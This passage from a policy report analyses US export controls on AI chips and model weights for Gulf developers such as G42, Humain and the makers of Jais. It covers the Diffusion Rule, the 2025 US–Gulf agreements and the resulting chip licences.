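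Other Emirati companies kept their Chinese suppliers. The telecoms operator Etisalat had hired Huawei in 2019 to build 5G towers, and the Washington Institute found that the UAE's ties with Huawei had deepened since. The UAE could therefore keep its ties to China while its main AI company presented itself as a US partner.

### Microsoft's investment and its safeguards

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. Smith told Bloomberg (2024) that Microsoft had received "strong encouragement from the US government". Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later said the government liked the investment because it wanted countries with a strong American military or economic presence to have an alternative to Huawei, and Microsoft offered one (Lim, 2024,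 *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*).

The safeguards are in what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between Microsoft and G42, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gives security assurances to its home government. The two states had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology at the time, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

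Microsoft executives described some of the terms to Reuters. G42 must check who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. It must also comply with American regulations as they change, so BIS could tighten G42's obligations without the companies renegotiating the contract.

Microsoft enforces the agreement. It can impose financial penalties on G42 and take a dispute to arbitration in London. Most countries recognise foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so Microsoft could pursue G42's assets abroad without first winning a case in the Emirati courts.

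Microsoft is an awkward choice of enforcer, though, because it owns part of G42 and sells services alongside it, including in Kenya, where the two companies announced a joint project in May 2024. A public finding that G42 had broken the rules would damage Microsoft's investment. But Microsoft also needs licences from the Commerce Department, and it would probably lose more by concealing a serious breach than by reporting it. The government can still refuse or revoke those licences, whatever the contract says.

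The full text remains secret, including the size of the penalties and most of the physical security measures. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. Smith described the Commerce Department's part in approving the deal as "informal", but said Raimondo made clear whether she approved.

Smith also told Reuters that a second phase, with no firm timeline, might include exporting model weights to the UAE. He meant the weights of valuable closed models, which could be stolen from Emirati data centres. Encryption can protect weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and Smith thought that promising methods of protecting them in use were at least a year away. As an alternative, Microsoft considered a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre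 with physical barriers around the chips and weights.

Microsoft wanted to prevent anyone from copying its partners' weights, whereas Inception had chosen to make the weights of Jais available to everyone. In May 2024 no American regulation restricted the export of AI models, although lawmakers were working on a bill that would have given officials clearer power to restrict such exports.

The first known chip approval under this arrangement came in September 2024, for a facility that Microsoft operates. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Microsoft must keep out people who are in China or who work for the Chinese government or any organisation headquartered there. It must also keep out people from other countries under US arms embargoes and parties on the Entity List or US sanctions lists. Nobody may use the facility to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

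These conditions restrict who can enter the building and who the training can be for. As reported, they would not stop an Emirati engineer from downloading a Chinese model and training it further on Microsoft's chips for a hospital in Abu Dhabi. If the hospital then published the resulting model, a company in Beijing could download it without using the facility.

G42's understanding with BIS, its contract with Microsoft and the September licence are all secret, but none of their known terms mentions publishing weights or using Chinese models. G42's own access to chips remained unsettled, and BIS did not license a large shipment to the company itself until November 2025. In a 2026 article about a possible sale of G42 to American owners, the technology news site TNW called the break with China the first of three concessions that each "bought a permission rather than a settlement".

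### The Jais models before and after the bargain

Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras released the first version of Jais on 30 August 2023, two days after the date on Nvidia's filing. It had 13 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence.

The developers' main difficulty was a shortage of Arabic text. They collected about 72 billion Arabic tokens, including 18 billion that they had machine-translated from English, and trained the model on them roughly 1.6 times over. They added 279 billion tokens of English and computer code so that the model could learn general knowledge and reasoning from more text. For the total of 395 billion tokens, the formula used above for Falcon gives about 3.1 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of the computing used for Falcon 40B.

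The developers trained Jais on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in California supplied by Cerebras. Because the machines stayed in the United States, the developers did not need an export licence to train the model. They did not need Huawei's equipment either, so removing it from G42's data centres in Abu Dhabi did not disrupt their work.

| Release | Date | Largest model | Starting point of largest model | Licence | Position in the bargain |
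|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | Trained from scratch | Apache 2.0 | Before the October 2023 rule |
| Jais 30B | November 2023 | 30 billion | Trained from scratch | Apache 2.0 | A month before G42 announced its break with Huawei |
| Jais family | August 2024 | 70 billion | Meta's Llama 2 | Apache 2.0 | Four months after the Microsoft investment |
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Trained from scratch | Apache 2.0 | A month after G42's own chip licence |

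The August 2024 release is the most useful evidence. It contained 20 models, from 590 million to 70 billion parameters, the largest more than five times the size of the original Jais. G42 published them when it had a strong reason to avoid annoying American officials, and the US government still approved the chip licence for Microsoft's facility a month later.

The largest model in that release was the first Jais flagship built on another developer's model, Llama 2, from the American company Meta. The Jais developers added Arabic words and word fragments to Llama 2's vocabulary and continued its pre-training on about 370 billion tokens, about 330 billion of them Arabic. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the extra training took less than a fifth of the computation Meta had used for its model of the same size.

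The saving in computation is enough to explain the choice of an American base model a few months after the Microsoft deal. The choice could look political, but none of the earlier Jais models had a Chinese base for G42 to abandon. For Jais 2, the developers returned to training from scratch and offered models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Jais is weak evidence that chip conditions leave developers free. It is mainly an Arabic model, and G42 trained it on American machines with an American partner, so officials in Washington had little to object to. We can't infer from Jais how they would have reacted to an equally open model built on Chinese work.

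The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined G42's stake in the chip maker Cerebras and cleared it in March 2025, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. The review had delayed Cerebras's plans to sell shares to the public. By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, though G42 was still its biggest customer, Semafor (2025) reported. Jais 2 came out the same month with open weights.

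## The January 2025 US rule on model weights, and why open models fell outside it

The known terms of G42's deal with Washington include nothing about publishing model weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered weights as well as chips. BIS reasoned that a hostile government could obtain an advanced model either by training one on a large cluster of chips or by getting hold of an existing model's weights. It therefore required licences worldwide for both chips and weights, with exceptions.

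### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups, usually called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including the UK, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy advanced chips without a licence once they certified how they would use them. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and BIS kept its existing strict rules for them. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier.

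To reach the top tier, a country's government needed measures to prevent diversion, and its companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied security. BIS did not explain why particular countries failed to qualify. The middle tier also included Israel, Poland and Switzerland, so a country's placement there did not necessarily reflect ties to China.

Licensing also depended on where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A G42 data centre in France would have needed a licence for chips that a French company could import without one.

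### How many chips the Gulf could have

BIS capped the chips it would license for each middle-tier country between 2025 and 2027. It would normally approve applications up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. It measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the score used to determine whether a chip needs a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800, so we can convert the cap into a number of H100s.

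| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company group and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Trusted data centre company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Trusted data centre company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

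Small orders needed no licence, but it is doubtful whether Gulf buyers could have used this exception. BIS opened it to every country outside the bottom tier. However, the rule also restricted which exceptions countries in group D:4 could use, according to the copy of its text in AGORA, an online archive of AI law (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). That group then included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the small-order exception is not among those the restriction allowed.

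### The terms for trusted data centres

The larger allowances were for validated end users, buyers that BIS had checked in advance. A company based in the top tier, such as Microsoft, could apply for a universal authorisation, which would let it build almost anywhere. It could put no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

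G42 or a Saudi company could apply for a national authorisation, which covered a single country. Chips imported under an authorisation did not count against the country's cap, and several companies could hold authorisations in the same country. The allowances permitted very large data centres, but BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

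In return, the company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. It had to follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology and tell BIS about any joint venture with a Chinese company. Its twice-yearly reports to BIS had to list its customers. It could not give former employees of the Chinese government or military unescorted access to the building.

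These conditions were much stricter about Chinese hardware than about Chinese models. A developer could probably have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen and trained it further on an approved cluster without breaking any of them. BIS did leave itself one possible way to intervene, by requiring approved companies to obey decisions under a separate Commerce Department programme that can prohibit foreign information technology. If the department had banned a Chinese model under that programme, those companies would have had to comply.

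An approved company needed BIS's permission to train, outside the top-tier countries, any model covered by the new weights control, or to rent chips to a middle-tier developer to train one. It could store such a model's weights only in a top-tier country or, with strict security, in a facility belonging to a top-tier company. A Gulf developer with access to chips would therefore have been limited in what it could train.

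### The control on closed weights

The new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. BIS used computation as a rough measure of capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It did not control models below that threshold because their weights were already stored around the world. The operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection or preparation.

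Anyone sending controlled weights to a company based outside the top tier needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. The agency worried that a single leak could not be undone, since anyone with the file could copy it and pass it on.

The security rules required operators to keep these weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a closed model with 750 gigabytes of weights, the size of the largest K2 Horizon, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 48 kilobytes per second. Customers abroad could still use such a model through an app or programming interface, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

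The threshold could also rise, because BIS excluded any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal weights when better ones were free. A Gulf developer that released a world-leading open-weight model would therefore have loosened US controls on every developer's closed models.

### Models trained abroad on American chips

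BIS also claimed control over weights produced outside the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS already applied one to chips that foreign factories make with American tools. The new version treated the data centre as a plant, the chips as its "major components", and the weights as its product.

Suppose a developer in Abu Dhabi had trained a closed model on Nvidia chips using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The chips were subject to the EAR and the model was above the threshold, so its weights would have been subject to the EAR too, even if no American had worked on them. The developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Saudi company in Riyadh, and BIS would probably have refused it. The control would still have applied if the developer had later fine-tuned the model on Chinese chips.

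The January 2025 rule tied chips to models more closely than any other public US rule of the period. It also gave developers who disliked American supervision an odd incentive to publish their weights openly, because they needed a licence to share them with one company in Riyadh but not to release them worldwide.

### Why BIS exempted published weights

The EAR had excluded published technology and software long before this rule. Broadly, material counts as published if it is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. BIS wrote the same exclusion into 4E091.

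The rule also exempted models made by training published weights further, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The largest model the Jais developers built from Meta's Llama 2 needed about 1.6 × 10²³ extra operations, less than a hundredth of this limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open models partly because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in openness, which could let small research groups study safety, governments examine the models for risks, and small companies build products that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make. Its example of such a product was translation software for foreign languages, which is close to what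 Gulf developers do for Arabic.

BIS said it was "not today imposing controls" on open weights and would keep watching the risks.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to anyone, which is what BIS feared a leak would do. The reasoning for leaving open models out of the rule therefore holds only while they are clearly less dangerous than closed ones. Five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters in use at a time. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the rule's threshold. A developer could evidently get close to the leading models with far less computation than the threshold.

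A model's licence might also have mattered. Apache 2.0 lets people redistribute weights freely, so a model under that licence clearly counts as published. Falcon 180B's status would have been more debatable because its licence limited hosting, but the model was too small for the rule to cover either way.

The conditions for trusted data centres had their own exemption. According to AGORA's copy, nothing in them was to "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". BIS had considered whether chip conditions should restrict publication and decided against it.

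BIS did not explain whether the exemption for publishing a model also covers the training beforehand. A model is not yet published while its developer is training it, so the limit on training controlled models in the Gulf might have stopped a very large model even if the developer intended to release it.

### How far below the threshold Gulf models were

The gap had little practical importance because no known Gulf model came close to 10²⁶ operations. We can estimate the computation with the formula used earlier for Falcon, six times the parameters times the training tokens. K2 Horizon's largest model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, so we count just the active ones. It has 23 billion active parameters out of 375 billion, and MBZUAI trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

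C ≈ 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

This is about 1/36 of the threshold. Falcon 180B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, was at about 1/26. Falcon 180B is three years older than K2 Horizon and has less than half as many total parameters, but it took more computation to train because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

The formula is approximate, but no plausible error would change the conclusion. Counting all 375 billion of K2 Horizon's parameters would still give only 4.5 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold. To reach the threshold with 23 billion active parameters, MBZUAI would have had to train the model on about 725 trillion tokens.

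The chip caps would not have prevented such a model either. BIS considered 1,700 H100s a small order, and that many chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed could do the computation for K2 Horizon in about seven weeks. A run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken 50,000 H100s, a middle-tier country's whole cap, about two months. Without a trusted data centre, a Gulf country would have had to use a large share of its national chip supply to train a controlled model in a reasonable time.

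### A rule that BIS does not enforce

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and publish a notice in the Federal Register to make the decision formal. The Under Secretary in charge of BIS told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Also on 13 May, Trump arrived in Riyadh to begin the Gulf visit that produced the May 2025 agreements.

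However, an announcement does not repeal a regulation, and on 7 August 2026 the government's online code of regulations still contained one of the rule's central sections, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. That section refers to 4E091 and the storage of model weights, and its latest amendment dated from 16 January 2025.

In its July 2026 rule for the UAE, published in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the worldwide chip requirement is still in the regulations, though BIS enforces it selectively. BIS also revised a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had created, but did not remove the rest. That month, the online record of the original Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) linked to a planned action titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

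AGORA labels the rule "now defunct", which fairly describes its practical effect. Legally, the text was still in force in August 2026, but BIS was choosing not to enforce most of it. BIS could therefore try to revive the control on weights by withdrawing its guidance, without writing a new rule. A company that had relied on the guidance would have a good defence against penalties for its past conduct. Reviving the control would also revive the exemption for published weights, because BIS wrote that exemption into the control itself.

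### American policy on open models since 2025

The Trump administration has encouraged open models. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, and it wanted the leading ones to be American. It left the decision to release a model to the developer. It also recommended better access to computing power for academics and start-ups, and help for smaller businesses to adopt open models.

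The plan sets priorities for federal agencies and does not bind any developer. It is also unclear how officials should apply it to the Gulf. An Emirati model trained from scratch on Nvidia chips competes with American open models but helps sell American hardware. A Saudi model built on a Chinese one would also help sell that hardware, but it would spread the Chinese technology that the White House wants American models to displace.

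The known binding measures since then concern chips, military uses and closed models. BIS issued a warning about Chinese customers on the day it announced the rescission, but whether that warning applies depends on the purpose of the training, not on whether the developer publishes the weights. The July 2026 rule for the UAE changed who may receive chips and other controlled goods there, and BIS listed no change to the rules on publishing weights.

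### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that this "export control directive" covered all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

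The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had given it only spoken evidence.

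*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the order a reversal. The order departed sharply from the Diffusion Rule, in which BIS had not restricted online access to closed models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

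Anthropic did not name the law behind the directive, so we cannot be sure which power the government used. It was most likely BIS's power to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2023. The directive also covers foreigners in the United States, which fits the EAR, since they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 never obtain its weights, and BIS has generally treated online computing services as outside its licence requirements. The government either read the EAR more broadly than before or relied on another national security power.

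The order worked because Anthropic could cut off access to the models. TII could not do the same for Falcon 40B. The US government could try to make Hugging Face remove the files, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

The episode also strengthened the Gulf's case for having its own models. Anthropic received the letter when it was after one in the morning in Abu Dhabi, so a ministry there that relied on Fable 5 could have lost access overnight. Customers abroad have no guarantee against another such order. TII was already making this argument in January 2026, months before the directive, when it cited "technological resilience."

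### What could bind a Gulf developer

Gulf developers do not have to follow any general US policy on publishing weights. BIS could still include a publication condition in an individual chip licence and enforce it by withholding the next shipment. The developer might avoid that condition by training on rented machines, unless the condition covered everything the company published.

BIS would find it harder to use a letter like the one to Anthropic, because it would first need jurisdiction over weights that an Emirati institute had trained in Abu Dhabi. Its most direct claim to that jurisdiction was the foreign direct product rule for weights, which covers neither published models nor closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

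Washington could also ask the Emirati or Saudi government for a promise, and the agreements of May 2025 gave it an opportunity to do so. Such a promise would not depend on the EAR and could cover models of any size, including those built on Chinese work. The two Gulf governments own or support the developers, so they could enforce it at home.

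## The 2025 agreements and the chip licences for G42 and Humain

When President Trump arrived in the Gulf in May 2025, his administration had just announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and had no replacement ready. Older rules still required a licence for every large chip shipment to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. That week BIS issued guidance that the Commerce Department would have to approve any deals, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). The administration could therefore ask both governments for promises about almost anything, including AI models, before it approved the shipments.

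### The framework with the UAE

On 15 May the American and Emirati governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its main project is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is to build. The 10-square-mile site has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Most of the expected tenants are American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft.

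The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Yousef Al Otaiba (2025), the Emirati ambassador to Washington, said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that 200 megawatts were planned for 2026. His embassy has since raised the figure to 500 megawatts.

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) reproduces the joint announcement, which is four paragraphs long. The governments agreed to protect critical technologies through "a set of joint commitments", which they did not list. They also agreed that the first data centre would meet American security standards, and that a working group would start monitoring progress within 30 days. The announcement does not mention AI models.

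It gives no number of chips either. Karen Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, reported a draft deal for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, from 2025 until at least 2027 and perhaps 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Fortune (2025) reported that G42 could have bought the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal.

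Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI project then announced, according to The National (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), noted that each new generation of chips is more powerful, so a fixed annual number allows more computing power every year. He wanted the limit set in total performance, as in the Diffusion Rule.

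The split between G42 and the American companies matters as much as the total. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that Washington has more ways to prevent misuse when an American company is responsible for the chips, and that a state-backed Gulf company controlling a very large cluster alone would be more worrying. The draft deal partly addressed this concern, although G42's one-fifth share was still far more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single Emirati company.

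### Humain and the partnership with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched the company Humain the day before Trump landed in Riyadh and put Tareq Amin in charge. Amin had run Aramco's digital subsidiary, according to the Milken Institute. Within days Humain had a $10 billion partnership with AMD, a joint plan with Amazon worth more than $5 billion, and an agreement with Nvidia for 18,000 chips, though none of the chips could be exported without a US licence.

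The United States and Saudi Arabia took another six months to reach an agreement. They signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The memorandum gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). The White House did not define foreign influence.

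On 19 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'*, 2025). The State Department's *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the areas the partnership covers: the supply of advanced chips, AI applications, data centres, "national capabilities" and investment. It refers to "shared security commitments" but does not name any.

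The Saudi text is even vaguer than the Emirati one. The Commerce Department mentioned customer checks and measures against diversion when it announced the Abu Dhabi campus, but the Saudi text includes neither. Any specific duties for Humain would have to be in its export licence.

### The approvals of 19 November 2025

The licences came the same day. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that the department had authorised exports to G42 and Humain. Each could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", then Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips. The approvals were conditional on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It said that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance and was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements,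 so some details may still have been open at that point. Amin, however, wrote on LinkedIn that Humain had received "the full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

Each company received much less than it wanted. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the yearly share in the draft deal. Humain had announced plans that day to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*.

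For training models, though, 35,000 chips is a lot. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the performance of the slightly older GB200 at about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, each company's allowance equals

35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100s

The Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 chips over three years. If the licensed chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could do the computation for the largest K2 Horizon model in about a day, and a run of 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights, in about five weeks. G42 and Humain would then have had the hardware to train a model far larger than any the Gulf had published. It is less clear whether they had the researchers and data, and both also need the chips to serve customers.

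Chip deliveries were slow. Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025, but G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The article attributes the delays to disputes within the American government and, from February 2026, the war with Iran, in which Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Humain still expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

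### What the companies had to promise

The best-documented terms concern customers. In May 2025 the US and the UAE promised to improve "Know-Your-Customer" checks on anyone using the Abu Dhabi campus. They reserved its computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. An Emirati model developer such as TII would therefore probably use the campus as a customer of an approved provider and have to pass its checks. Just Security reported that the export licences for the UAE also limited China's remote access to data centres there. It did not report how strict the limits were or whether G42's licence had the same wording as the others.

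G42 has what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and safeguards for the parts of its data centres that contain controlled American chips. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. G42 lists physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and the separation of controlled equipment from other systems. It modelled these on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for information systems. G42 said that the Commerce Department had approved the arrangement, but the department's public statement does not name it.

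In February 2026, three months after the approval, G42 announced a plan to track its American chips and the work they do, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). The system would confirm each chip's location and use cryptography to record computing jobs down to individual tokens, which would let American officials see whether a barred customer was using the chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as a pilot and quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, calling it "a voluntary framework". The system is therefore poor evidence of what the licence required, though BIS could make such a system compulsory in a later licence.

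In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for its licence, Amin said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy equipment from Huawei. "I will never do that", he told Bloomberg (*Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). G42 had made a similar break with Huawei two years earlier, but Humain was a new company with no Huawei servers to remove. The promise covers Humain's purchases, not the Saudi state's. Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh when Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* examined the agreements.

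At Washington's request, the UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. If the Emiratis completed the 5-gigawatt campus, they would have to fund another 5 gigawatts in the United States. This commitment seems to have affected the timing of licences. BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE only after the Emiratis had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount", TechInformed reported, citing Reuters and Bloomberg. When G42 received its own approval, Peng Xiao promised that it would keep matching in the United States what it built at home.

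| Known term | Applies to | Where it comes from | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Abu Dhabi campus | Government announcement | Customers |
| Computing power reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Abu Dhabi campus | Government announcement | Customers |
| Limits on remote access from China | UAE data centres | Reported licence condition | Customers |
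| Measures to prevent diversion | UAE | Government announcement | Hardware and access to it |
| Physical and digital security, staff screening, audits | G42 | Company and ambassador's statements | Hardware |
| Tracking of chips and computing jobs | G42 | Voluntary company plan | Hardware and customers |
| No Huawei equipment | Humain | Company's guarantee to US officials | Suppliers |
| Matching investment in the US | UAE | Government agreement | Investment |

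No known term restricts the publication of model weights, and none forbids G42 or Humain to use a Chinese base model.

A few phrases come close to setting a condition on AI models. The UAE embassy describes the 2025 framework as a benchmark for "securing AI models, semiconductors and data". Here, securing a model most likely means protecting a closed one, such as OpenAI's, from theft. G42 also said its tracking system would give assurance about the "origin" of computing jobs. That could mean the customer who sent the job or, less probably, the model the customer is running. If it means the model, American officials might learn that somebody was training a Chinese model on G42's chips, but they would still need a rule against it.

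The licences are confidential, so either could contain a clause about models, but this seems unlikely. The administration wanted to convince Congress that the terms were strict, and a ban on Chinese models would have been easy to advertise. Humain's September 2026 release of humain-m3, which is built on a Chinese model, also suggests that its licence had no such ban.

Even proposals for tougher terms paid little attention to open models. In one article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested that companies receiving many chips should cut their ownership ties to China, remove Chinese technology such as Huawei's networking equipment, and report regularly on where the chips were. A Lawfare article proposed that the Gulf states replace Chinese cloud services and limit their investments in Chinese AI. It gave the example of TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services platform, which ran on the Chinese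 company Tencent's cloud. Removing Chinese technology could be read to include models, but neither article mentions downloading one.

Moolenaar came closest to asking for control over releases. In June 2025 he sent Lutnick eight recommendations, including that all training of frontier models, the most capable ones, should take place in the United States. He wrote that their weights should stay "physically and legally under U.S. control". A Gulf developer could not publish a frontier model's weights under that condition, because anyone could then copy them. There is no sign that the Commerce Department adopted the idea. Moolenaar also warned about the spread of Chinese AI, but his eight recommendations did not include asking partners to stop using Chinese models.

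### The call to publish the requirements

In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, urged the Commerce Department to publish its security and reporting requirements. He thought this would replace a "vague mandate" with clear rules for chip makers and data centre operators, who need to know them before they invest. He wanted public standards for site security, cybersecurity and preventing technology from leaking to restricted countries. He also asked for a fixed timetable from approval to delivery, because AI chips lose value quickly.

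Soliman supports the sales and wanted more of them. By his figures, a 1-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000 chips, so each company's 35,000 would fill only 7% of one. Publishing the requirements would help sceptics of the sales too. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that the Gulf partnerships lacked clear mechanisms for governance and oversight, and outsiders can hardly judge whether the companies are meeting requirements they have never seen.

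The financial tie between G42's chair and Trump's family is another reason to make the terms public. Before the approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had started with the family of his envoy Steve Witkoff, as Just Security noted. This does not prove that the investment influenced the licence, but it makes it harder for the administration to ask people to trust secret conditions. BIS could publish a general standard, as it did for trusted data centres in the Diffusion Rule, without releasing either company's licence.

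### The dispute over diversion

Critics of the approvals worried that somebody might ship the chips on to China, or that a Chinese company might use them over the internet while they stayed in the Gulf. In its public replies, the administration dealt mainly with shipping.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in July 2025 that inspectors could easily keep track of the servers. He said the chips were more like mainframe computers than the "diamonds in a briefcase" people imagined (Combs 2025, *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made a similar point about racks that weigh tonnes.

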